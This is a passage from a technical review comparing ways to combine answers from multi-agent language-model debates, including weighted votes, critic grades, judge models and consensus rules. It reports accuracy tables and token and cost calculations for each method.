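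The same model's ratings of whether its answers were true did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.47 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so weights based on them would have slightly favoured wrong answers.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

It might seem impossible to estimate how accurate an agent is without knowing any of the answers. But if agents err independently, the more accurate ones agree with the others more often. On a yes-or-no question, agents i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

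aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ),

which can also be written as

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

In the panel with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong agent agrees with each weaker one on 58% of questions, and the weaker ones agree with each other on 52%. The left side of the second equation is 0.16 for the two pairs that include the strong agent and 0.04 for the third pair. For the strong agent, (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives p = 0.9. The three agreement rates are enough to recover all three accuracies, provided every agent does better than chance.

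Ai and colleagues use this principle in two methods. OW-L finds the accuracies that best fit the observed patterns of agreement and puts them into the log-odds formula. OW-I uses another voting rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), to produce a provisional answer key, then scores each agent against it.

ISP can also choose answers on its own. For each possible answer, it takes the number of votes and subtracts the number that would be expected if the other agents had answered differently. Suppose that two agents are always right, two guess, and both guessers choose the same wrong answer, so a majority vote is tied at two to two. The two reliable agents have always agreed in the past, so if one had answered differently, the other would have too. The guessers' votes don't help predict other votes in this way. The expected counts are therefore 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for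 the wrong one, and ISP chooses the right answer because it received more votes than expected.

The researchers tested these methods on independent answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, without a debate. The task in UltraFeedback is to choose the better of two responses, and the task in ARMMAN is to identify which women are likely to drop out of a maternal health programme that gives them information by phone. OW-L and OW-I had identical scores.

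| Test | Majority vote | ISP | OW-L and OW-I | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.26 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.01 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The weights added between 0.5 and 1.5 points to a majority vote. On MMLU, the four models disagreed on only 31% of the questions, and no choice of weights can change the result on the rest. The best single model still did better than the weighted vote on MMLU, though identifying it requires labelled questions. OW-I's MMLU score fell to 88.64% when the panel included all eight models in the study, some of them weaker models from the same families, so the weights did not fully offset the effect of the weaker models.

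These methods can badly misestimate accuracy when models share errors. Suppose the two 0.6 agents are copies that always agree with each other, and each agrees with the strong agent on 58% of questions, as before. The same calculation now estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the strong agent's at 58%. Real models are not exact copies, and in this study the weighted votes still beat the majority vote. But similar models can raise one another's estimated accuracy without being right more often.

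### Critics' grades, changed answers and shared reasoning

Confidence and agreement rates don't measure the content of an argument. Three other systems use what the agents write or how they change their answers as evidence.

In *WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026), some agents, the solvers, answer a problem, often one with an image, and others, the critics, grade each solution 0 for wrong, 1 for unsure or 2 for right. Another model summarizes the criticism as questions for the next round. An answer's final score is the sum of its grades over all solvers, critics and rounds, with later rounds counting more. The critics evaluate answers as a judge model would, but no single critic picks the winner.

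Some critics are much less reliable than others, so WISE uses a version of the Dawid-Skene model to adjust the answers and grades. The original model is a statistical method from 1979 for combining reports from observers whose error rates are unknown. It starts from a provisional set of right answers and estimates how often each agent gives one response when another is correct. It then uses these error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This requires a batch of problems, but they don't need to be labelled. WISE treats each agent in each round as a separate observer, because an agent may become more or less reliable during a debate.

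The table compares ways of combining the answers from several debates. SMART-840 consists of children's mathematics competition problems.

| Solvers and test | Majority vote | Grades as weights | Grades with error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3, SMART-840 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SMART-840 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, SMART-840 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
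| o4-mini, Gemma 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, VisualPuzzles | 57.3 | 58.1 | 59.8 |

In the second row, the critics included the small model Phi-4, and using their grades directly was worse than ignoring them. With the error model, the system beat the majority vote in every row. For the GPT-5.2 panel, the most recent, the grades alone added only 0.2 points and the error model added another 1.8. GPT-5.2 by itself scored 72.0%.

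*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores answers partly by which ones agents switch to and from. Each answer gets 20 points for every agent that gives it in round 0. In round k, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20/(k + 1) points to it, while an agent that switches subtracts 25/(k + 1) points from its old answer and adds 30/(k + 1) to its new one. The reasoning is that an agent told to switch only after finding an error has probably found one. Unlike WISE, Free-MAD gives later rounds less weight, because agents that have read more of the debate are more likely to be following the majority.

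Suppose three agents first answer A and one answers B, and one of the three then switches to B. A majority vote after the switch is tied. Free-MAD scores A at 60 − 12.5 + 20 = 67.5 points and B at 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, so A wins.

Free-MAD has the largest reported gain of any scheme in this section. With ordinary debate prompts, replacing a majority vote in the last round with these scores raised average accuracy on eight tests from 54.1% to 61.4%. With prompts that told agents to resist the majority, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.4%. But the panels were weak and unusually mixed. Six of the tests used four agents based on Qwen1.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B, and four-agent panels often tie, so a majority vote has to pick between the tied answers at random. The scores also give most weight to the round 0 answers, which Cui and colleagues observed were sometimes better than the answers after debate. None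 of the four systems they compared was a plain vote over the round 0 answers, so it is unclear how much the changes of answer contributed to the gain.

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, give weight to individual steps of reasoning. Four models each write three solutions without seeing the others. Another model breaks the 12 solutions into steps, and the system merges steps that mean the same thing. A basic fact has a weight equal to the share of solutions that state it. For a step c that depends on earlier ones, the weight is

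W(c) = α(c) × φ(c),

where α(c) is the share of solutions that contain the step and φ(c) is the average weight of its premises. If different solutions reach the step from different premises, the system uses the set with the highest average. A step in 8 of 12 solutions whose premises average 0.5 has a weight of 0.33. The final answers are steps too, and the one with the highest weight wins.

On seven tests of law, science, medicine, narrative reasoning and logic, this method scored 69.4%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same 12 solutions. It corrected 110 wrong majority answers and changed 91 right ones to wrong ones. The benefit was clearest on the 5.3% of questions where the vote was tied. The step weights chose the right answer on 49.4% of these, compared with 40.9% for a random choice. The method's main advantage is that a reader can see where two answers diverge. In one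 tax problem, the solutions split six to six, and the system traced the wrong answer to a miscalculation that appeared in only two of the solutions.

The study also reran ReConcile on newer models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Phi-4. ReConcile averaged 69.5%, half a point above the majority vote, but used about twice as many tokens. It was 4.9 points better than the majority vote on medical questions and 5.5 points worse on stories about where characters would look for an object. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that on the stories, the agents may have talked one another into a shared error.

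### When should one agent overrule two?

Fixed weights for a three-agent panel on a yes-or-no question either always let one particular agent overrule the other two or never do. A better rule would decide case by case, and in *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a rule could gain. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests and debated each for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). A majority vote scored 74.3% on all the questions, while a rule that always chose the correct side in a split would have scored 84.3%.

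Most attempts to overrule the majority will do harm, because the majority starts with odds of about 2.9 to 1 in its favour. A sign that the lone agent is right, such as a newly found error, justifies a reversal only if it appears more than 2.9 times as often when the lone agent is right as when it is wrong. GPT-4o, judging from the full transcripts, reversed the majority 164 times and was right in 70 cases and wrong in 94, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

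Minority Sentinel uses a small classifier built from decision trees to decide whether to reverse the majority vote. The classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right from 22 features of the debate, including whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout, whether it introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. The system reverses the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold. Of its 48 reversals, 39 were right. The net gain was 1.7 points, about a sixth of what a perfect rule would have gained.

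The classifier did best where agents behaved differently when they were wrong. On GSM8K's math problems, all 11 of its reversals were right, and it gained 8.0 points. On CommonsenseQA, the minority was right in 47% of the splits, the highest rate of the six tests, but the classifier recovered only 3 of those 54 right answers and made 2 wrong reversals. Agents behaved much the same on these questions whether they were right or wrong, so their behavior gave little evidence of when the minority was right.

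The overall gain is probably somewhat overstated. He et al. trained and tested the classifier on separate questions, but they chose a different threshold for each test using the same predictions they reported results on. With the best single threshold for all six tests, the gain was 1.1 points. Eight of the features came from GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, but the gain was still 1.4 points without them.

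### Overconfidence and the need for labelled data

Overconfidence does not always change the outcome of a vote. Suppose that votes are weighted by log-odds and three agents have calibrated confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with the two 0.7 agents agreeing against the third. If every agent doubles its log-odds, stating 0.94, 0.84 and 0.84, all the weights double and the same side wins. If only the 0.8 agent does so, its weight rises to 2.77, above the other two agents' combined 1.69, and the less probable answer wins. ReConcile's single table cannot correct this, but Platt scaling can if it is fitted to each agent separately on labelled questions.

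The other schemes mostly avoid stated confidence, but they can have similar problems. A critic in WISE that gives every solution a 2 adds nothing to a majority vote. In Free-MAD, an agent that never changes its answer keeps adding points to it, whether or not it is correct.

| Source of the weights | Labelled questions needed | Gain over a majority vote, in points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
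| Calibrated confidence, Lin and Hooi | yes | 0.6, from the final choice alone | unequal overconfidence |
| Agreement within groups of samples, Sakai and colleagues | no | 1.5 | one model repeating an error |
| Agreement between models, Ai and colleagues | no | 0.5 to 1.5 | errors that models share |
| Critics' grades with an error model, Cherian and colleagues | no | 1.2 to 4.2 | errors that critics share |
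| Changes of answer, Cui and colleagues | no | 7.4 to 8.7 | agents that switch without good reason |
| Shared reasoning steps, Parulekar and colleagues | no | 0.4 | false steps that many solutions contain |
| Classifier trained on debates, He and colleagues | yes | 1.7 | few labelled examples of split votes |

These gains come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. The majority votes also differ, because some count independent answers and others count answers that a debate has already changed.

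## Does a panel's vote choose better answers than a judge?

Most of the weighting schemes described above beat a majority vote by less than two points. A judge model could gain more by choosing a correct answer that only one agent gave, but it can also reject a correct one that most agents gave. In experiments so far, an untrained judge no stronger than the debaters has usually done slightly worse than a majority vote. Judges have beaten the vote when they had special training or when the debaters gave them evidence they could check. Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025.

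### When does it pay to overrule the majority?

A judge that picks from the agents' answers can beat a majority vote only by overruling the majority. Let M be the number of questions on which the majority is right, and m the number on which the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right. Suppose the judge overturns a share l of the right majorities and rescues a share r of the right minorities. It then answers more questions correctly than the vote if

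r × m > l × M, or equivalently r / l > M / m.

GPT-4o fell short of this threshold when it judged the split debates in He and colleagues' study. It sided with 40% of the correct minorities and overruled 18% of the correct majorities, so r / l was only 2.2, when it had to exceed 2.9.

The condition is harder to meet with a stronger panel, so a judge has to be much more selective about overruling good agents. When three independent agents with the same accuracy p split two to one on a yes-or-no question, M / m equals p / (1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 0.7 and 9 when p is 0.9.

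Shared errors make the judge's task easier. If two of the three agents always give the same answer, M / m falls to 1 at any accuracy, because when the third agent disagrees, the pair is wrong and the third agent right as often as the reverse. To beat the vote, a judge then only has to choose right minorities more often than it overturns right majorities. That is hard if the judge shares the pair's error.

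### A judge no stronger than the debaters

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing the final answer: a majority vote, a judge that read the agents' full solutions, and AgentAuditor, a judge they built that reads only the points where the solutions diverge. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the judge was in the same class as the debaters.

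They tried all three methods with ordinary debate and with DyLan, GPTSwarm and AgentPrune, systems that adjust which agents take part or exchange messages. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and problems from the AMC mathematics competitions.

| Debate system | Majority vote | Ordinary judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 56.3 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| DyLan | 56.0 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
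| GPTSwarm | 56.7 | 55.7 | 59.8 |
| AgentPrune | 56.1 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

The ordinary judge scored lower than the majority vote in 11 of the 16 combinations of system and test. AgentAuditor beat the vote in all 16, by 3.2 points on average.

AgentAuditor splits each solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, forming a tree in which solutions share a path while they agree and branch where they differ. At each branching point, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It checks facts, logic and assumptions, picks a branch, and continues until it reaches an answer. In the treasure-chest problem from the first section, two solutions might agree on 140 rubies and then split between 280 and 245 emeralds, so the auditor would have to check only the emerald calculation.

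The system can also keep several branches open. If they lead to different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself. Keeping several branches open improved the results, because otherwise one early mistake could rule out the right solution.

An auditor without special training may favour the branch that more agents support, even when its evidence is weaker. The researchers therefore trained theirs on problems with known answers, pairing a branch that led to the right answer with one that didn't. The right branch was only sometimes the more popular one, so the auditor couldn't learn to rely on the number of supporters.

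The next table shows how often each method rejected a correct majority answer and how often it chose a correct minority answer. It includes a third kind of judge, which solves the problem from scratch.

| Method | GSM8K, overturned | GSM8K, rescued | AMC, overturned | AMC, rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 10.4% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 72.7% |
| Judge that solves the problem again | 23.1% | 34.7% | 25.0% | 3.6% |
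| AgentAuditor | 2.7% | 65.4% | 8.3% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, the ordinary judge's ratio of rescues to reversals was 0.64, so it could beat the vote only if right minorities outnumbered right majorities. AgentAuditor's ratio was 24. On the AMC problems, the ordinary judge's ratio was 4.4. The majority was right less than 20% of the time, which left more minorities to rescue. Even so, the judge beat the vote on AMC in only two of the four systems. The AMC rates are probably based on very few questions, since 9, 10 and 11 out of 12 would give exactly the three figures for right majorities.

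These results show that a judge can beat a vote without being a larger model, but the tree may not be the reason, because the ordinary judge lacked the auditor's training. The advantage also shrinks as the debaters improve. In ordinary debates on GSM8K, AgentAuditor beat the majority vote by 3.7 points with Llama 3B but by only 0.4 with Qwen 7B, whose majority vote was already right 93.6% of the time. Reading only the disputed steps saves tokens. Excluding the debate itself, AgentAuditor used 973 per question and the ordinary judge used 1,762.

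### What the debaters tell the judge

How well a judge decides also depends on the debate it reads. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) kept the models the same and changed the debaters' instructions. Two agents had to decide whether another model's response contained an error, and the first agent's model also served as the judge.

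In competitive debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, each agent defends an assigned side and tries to persuade the judge. In ColMAD, the researchers' own method, the agents work together. Each agent adds points the other missed, concedes the other's correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims. The agents also quote their evidence, and the system checks that each quotation matches the source exactly.

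The table gives F2 scores averaged over three error-detection tasks. The score is F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), where P is the share of flagged responses that contain an error and R is the share of faulty responses that the system flags. It weights R more heavily than P.

| First agent and judge | Second agent | Better single agent | Vote | Competitive debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
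| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate did worse than the vote for all six pairs, and ColMAD did better than the vote for all six. A third version, in which the agents sought consensus, beat the vote for five pairs but did worse than ColMAD for all six.

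Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and the judge then missed many real errors. Chen and colleagues explain this with a model from game theory. A debater that gains only by winning has no reason to send informative messages, so there is an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the debate. An ideal judge would ignore such messages and do no worse than without the debate, but a real one may believe them. This argument concerns the worst case and is compatible with other experiments in which competitive debate helped a judge.

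The choice of judge also mattered much more in competitive debate. Across judges, competitive debate's average F2 score varied by 22.9 points, while ColMAD's varied by 0.03. A judge seems to need less skill to recognise the better case when the agents supply quotations that the system has checked.

ColMAD's advantage over voting is less decisive than it appears in the table. The vote was a particularly weak one because two agents that disagree have no majority. F2 also gives recall more weight than precision, which favors systems that flag more responses. On F1, which weights the two equally, ColMAD's average lead over the vote falls from 6.7 points to 3.3. But when the researchers sampled both agents repeatedly to get more votes, the vote's F2 score levelled off at about 82 by 28 calls, still below ColMAD's.

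### A larger judge for the remaining disagreements

A judge can also be larger than the debaters. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) paired seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in all 21 combinations. Each pair read short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each accompanied by a social rule, and decided whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. They could answer yes, no, or neither if the rule didn't apply to the story.

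Both agents answered, commented on each other's answer and then answered again. If they still disagreed, Gemma 2 27B read the whole exchange and made the final decision. The debate itself raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 69.1% for the first agent in each pair and from 67.5% to 74.2% for the second.

After the debate, both agents were right on 63.7% of the stories. The judge's decisions raised final accuracy to 76.3%. Picking one of the two answers at random would have given 71.9%, and a perfect judge 79.9%. These figures imply that exactly one agent was right on about 16% of the stories, and that the judge chose correctly in roughly 78% of those cases.

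The judge therefore added 4.4 points over a random choice. In Lin and Hooi's experiments with calibrated confidence, following the more confident agent added only 0.6. The models and tests differ, but both results involve pairs of agents, which can't settle a disagreement by majority. Having a larger model read the arguments appears to work much better in that case than comparing confidence scores.

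But Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2% by itself when given the same rules, 2.9 points more than the average debate it judged. Only two of the 21 pairs did better, both with 79.7%. The judged result beat both debaters in just 11 pairs, so in the other 10, always following the better debater would have been at least as good. Asking the judge directly is the first thing to try when it is much stronger than the panel. The debate's advantage was that it needed the larger model for at most 36% of the stories.

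### Voting on solutions and agreeing on one

Many debate systems use neither a judge nor a vote. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 13.4% of systems rely on a judge's evaluation of the arguments, and 20.6% continue until the agents reach consensus. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared consensus with voting while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Each panel had three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas.

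Under the consensus rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate ends when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agree. Under the voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then vote on the solutions proposed so far. Voting this way differs from counting each agent's own answer because an agent can vote for a solution another agent wrote, so each voter does a small part of the judging.

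The table gives averages over the three consensus rules and over three of the four voting rules. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD 2.0, where they are F1 scores.

| Test | One agent, step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
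| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average on the three knowledge tests. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on the other three, which the researchers class as reasoning tests. They suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus gives agents repeated chances to catch a factual error.

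The division into knowledge and reasoning is less clear than these averages suggest. Voting's advantage comes almost entirely from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0, since the two rules nearly tied on StrategyQA. On SQuAD 2.0, though, consensus was better at recognising questions that the text didn't answer. The differences on MMLU and GPQA are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Voting panels also held longer discussions, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 for consensus panels, so some of the gap on MuSR may come from the additional discussion. The researchers varied the number of rounds before a vote only on StrategyQA, where longer discussion slightly lowered accuracy.

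The fourth voting rule, approval voting, let agents vote for as many solutions as they liked. It often failed because the agents approved every solution, and 59% of its debates ended without a decision. If models tend to approve everything, the voting rule has to make each agent choose between solutions.

Two further changes limited how much the agents influenced one another. In the standard procedure, agents speak in turn, so later agents see earlier answers before giving their own. Having every agent draft a solution first raised scores by up to 3.3 points, and a procedure that restricted communication raised them by up to 7.4. Both results fit voting theory, in which independent answers provide more evidence.

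### Answers that a program cannot count

A vote needs answers that a program can match, so it can't be used for most writing. *ROUNDTABLE POLICY* (2025) describes a system for scientific questions and research proposals that combines answers according to each agent's track record. An additional model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a new one, so the system doesn't hold a vote, although the paper's subtitle mentions "confidence-weighted consensus".

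The system learns its weights before it is used. Nine agents answer practice questions, and a committee of grader models gives each answer a score from −100 to 100, along with a 95% confidence interval. The system averages the scores over the graders and then over the practice rounds. If s is an agent's score in round j, its record R for that subject becomes

R(new) = (1 − 1/j) × R(old) + (1/j) × s.

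The confidence intervals are averaged in the same way. The resulting table has a record for every agent in every subject and stays fixed once practice ends.

In one example, the question is why crystals start to form faster when a liquid is well below its freezing point but grow faster when it is just below. The aggregator received the agents' answers, an instruction to consider their past performance, and their records, including 85.9 ± 4.3 for GPT-4o, 72.1 ± 6.0 for Llama 3.3 and 67.3 ± 7.6 for Gemini 2.0. No formula converts these numbers into votes, so their influence depends on how the aggregator interprets them. The graders gave the combined answer 89.5, and gave those three agents' answers 85.5, 77.5 and 63.3.

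The researchers tested the system on ScienceEval, which has questions from nine subjects, and ScienceNarrative, where the task is to write research proposals. The graders score the proposals for creativity, rigour and coherence. The table also includes mixture-of-agents, in which models propose answers and a further model call merges them. The gains are average relative improvements over the nine single agents.

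| Method | ScienceEval gain | Tokens per task | ScienceNarrative gain | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 | 2.4% | 6,260 |
| Weighted vote | 3.7% | 4,830 | 2.8% | 6,260 |
| Debate | 11.0% | 14,510 | 5.1% | 18,880 |
| Debate with confidence | 11.4% | 14,620 | 8.9% | 18,970 |
| Debate with a judge | 11.1% | 15,020 | 6.2% | 19,460 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 13.4% | 15,310 | 9.3% | 19,750 |
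| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 5,360 | 11.0% | 6,950 |

Adding a judge to debate made almost no difference on ScienceEval and added about one point on ScienceNarrative. The paper's main text doesn't name the judge model, so it is unclear whether a stronger one would have helped more. (The detailed results give debate with a judge a score of 94.05 on optics. This must be a misprint, because it would put that method ahead of Roundtable Policy overall.)

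The two voting methods gained the least. A vote can only return a text that some agent has already written, whereas an aggregator can combine the best parts of several. But the votes also did poorly on the GSM8K mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to count. The majority vote scored 85.9 on these questions, below the scores of four of its nine members, while Roundtable Policy scored 94.8. The majority vote gave all nine agents equal weight, although two were much weaker than the rest at mathematics.

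The size of Roundtable Policy's lead over the other methods is uncertain. The researchers consider it comparable to mixture-of-agents and the debate methods on ScienceEval. Its biology score there was the lowest of any multi-agent method. On ScienceNarrative it led the runner-up by at most 1.23 points on any criterion, and the graders often disagreed on how to rank the proposals. Graders of the same kind had also produced the track records that Roundtable Policy follows, which could favour it. When four small models graded the outputs again, Roundtable Policy ranked first on ScienceEval with all four, but second to mixture-of-agents on ScienceNarrative with two.

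When the track records came from a single practice round, the combined answers were worse than the average agent's, but they improved with more rounds. Replacing the aggregator with a weaker model hurt the answers less than limiting the records to one round. Good records seem to be a substitute for discussion that uses about a third of the tokens.

The experiment does not show whether they also need an aggregator. Its weighted vote used the agents' confidence rather than their track records. On questions whose answers can be counted, the same table could supply the weights for an ordinary vote with no aggregator or judge, but the experiment did not test that method.

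## How much compute does each method use, and how can it be reduced?

Removing the judge from a debate saves little compute because the agents make nearly all the model calls. Most of the compute goes to agents answering several times and rereading one another's answers before each new attempt. Developers can reduce compute use by skipping the debate on some questions, ending it early, or showing each agent fewer messages.

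### Counting calls and tokens

Suppose N agents answer independently and then discuss for R rounds. Each agent makes one call in round 0 and one in every discussion round, so the debate takes N(R + 1) calls. Let the question be q tokens long and each answer a tokens long. Every call includes the question, and in each discussion round every agent also reads all N answers from the round before, including its own. The totals are

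input tokens = N(R + 1)q + N²Ra,

output tokens = N(R + 1)a.

A debate with three agents and two discussion rounds takes nine calls, three for the initial answers and three in each discussion round. If the question is 200 tokens long and each answer is 300, including the question in every call uses 1,800 input tokens. In each discussion round, each agent also reads three answers, which adds 5,400 input tokens over the two rounds. The debate therefore uses 7,200 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens.

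The table compares this with other methods. It assumes that a judge reads the question and the three final answers and writes 300 tokens. Calls that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so the last column shows the number of steps that must run one after another.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 200 | 300 | 1 |
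| Majority vote, three samples | 3 | 600 | 900 | 1 |
| Majority vote, nine samples | 9 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 1 |
| Three candidates and a judge | 4 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Debate and a vote | 9 | 7,200 | 2,700 | 3 |
| Debate and a judge | 10 | 8,300 | 3,000 | 4 |

Replacing the judge at the end of this debate with a vote removes one call in ten. But if the debate and vote replace a pipeline of three candidates and a judge, they multiply the calls and output tokens by 2.25 and the input tokens by 4.2. Counting the three candidates' answers without a debate also removes the judge, and it uses less compute than the original pipeline.

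Because of the squared term, input grows faster than output as the panel gets larger. Going from three agents to six doubles output to 5,400 tokens but increases input 3.5 times, to 25,200. Weights based on stated confidence add only a few tokens to each answer, while a system such as WISE also uses compute for its critics' calls.

Token use varies with the design of the debate. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran three agents for two rounds on mathematics tests and used about 14 to 20 times as many tokens as a single call. The worked case gives 20 times, counting input and output together. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) measured only 3.9 to 6.2 times for the design of Liang and colleagues, probably because its judge can end the debate after one exchange. On text questions, a vote over five samples used about as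 many tokens as that debate.

### Tokens, money and running time

How much more a debate costs than a single call depends on the relative prices of input and output tokens. In the worked case, the debate costs 19.8 times as much as a single call if input and output tokens are priced the same. It costs 12.2 times as much if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the ratio *CascadeDebate* (Chang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) assumes. The second multiple is lower because most of the extra tokens in a debate are input.

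Output makes up a still larger share of the tokens when models reason at length before answering. Suppose each agent generates 3,000 tokens of private reasoning before its 300-token answer, and the other agents see only the answer. Output then rises to 29,700 tokens while input stays at 7,200. If input and output tokens are priced equally, the debate costs 10.5 times as much as a single call, which is close to the ratio of nine calls to one.

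Prompt caching reduces the compute needed for rereading. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them, usually at a lower price, when another prompt to the same model begins with the same text. In the worked case, only 2,000 of the 7,200 input tokens are new: the question, the three answers from round 0 and the three from the first discussion round. The full saving requires a panel made up of copies of one model, with the shared text first in each prompt. In a mixed panel, every model must process the text itself, so 6,000 of the 7,200 tokens are new. Calls sent at the same moment may also miss the cache because none has filled it yet.

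Running time depends mainly on how many steps must run in sequence and how long the answers are. Answer length matters because a model can process its input tokens in parallel but generates output one token at a time. A nine-sample vote can take little longer than a single call if all nine run at once, whereas a debate has to wait for its slowest agent in every round. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) timed a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on GSM8K. A vote over their first answers took 10.0 seconds, while a debate with four further rounds used five times as many calls and took 42.2 seconds.

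### One token limit for three methods

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Amazon Web Services, May 2026) compared a single call, a vote and a debate, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question. The vote used three samples of up to 320 tokens each. The debate used seven calls. Two agents each wrote an opening of up to 192 tokens, a rebuttal of up to 128 and a closing of up to 64, and then a moderator gave a verdict of up to 192. The moderator is a judge model, so the study doesn't test a debate that ends in a vote.

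The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. They answered 150 GSM8K problems and 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining two to four facts from passages about 2,000 tokens long. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a perfect selector, which gets a question right if any of the three methods does.

| Test and model | Single call | Vote | Debate | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
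| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

Debate ranked first only with Llama on MuSiQue. With Llama on GSM8K, it did much worse than the vote, perhaps because 192 tokens is too few for some worked solutions. Ministral's vote result on GSM8K is also suspect, since it was 16 points below the single call. Hu and colleagues found nonsensical arithmetic and missing answers among Ministral's samples and suspect that their sampling settings were too random for this model.

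The perfect selector gained about 14 points over the best single method on MuSiQue, but a real system could not achieve all of that gain. Even three repeats of the same vote would disagree on some questions, and a perfect selector would pick whichever repeat happened to be right.

Spending differed between methods even though they had the same limit. The table gives typical figures for Llama on MuSiQue, at Amazon's March 2026 price of $0.22 per million input or output tokens.

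| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 2,000 | 9 | $0.44 |
| Vote | 3 | 6,000 | 26 | $1.33 |
| Debate | 7 | 14,000 | 518 | $3.19 |

The debate cost 2.4 times as much as the vote and 7.3 times as much as the single call. Input made up 96% of its cost because each of the seven calls included the passages. The actual cost would be slightly higher, since the estimate allows 2,000 input tokens per call and omits the messages that the agents and moderator read. The estimate also omits prompt caching, which would greatly reduce the cost because the passages are the same in every call.

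Hu and colleagues then asked whether disagreement among the three samples could identify the questions worth debating. The next table divides Llama's MuSiQue questions by how the samples voted.

| Three samples | Questions | Right by vote | Wrong votes that debate fixed | Right votes that debate broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
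| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

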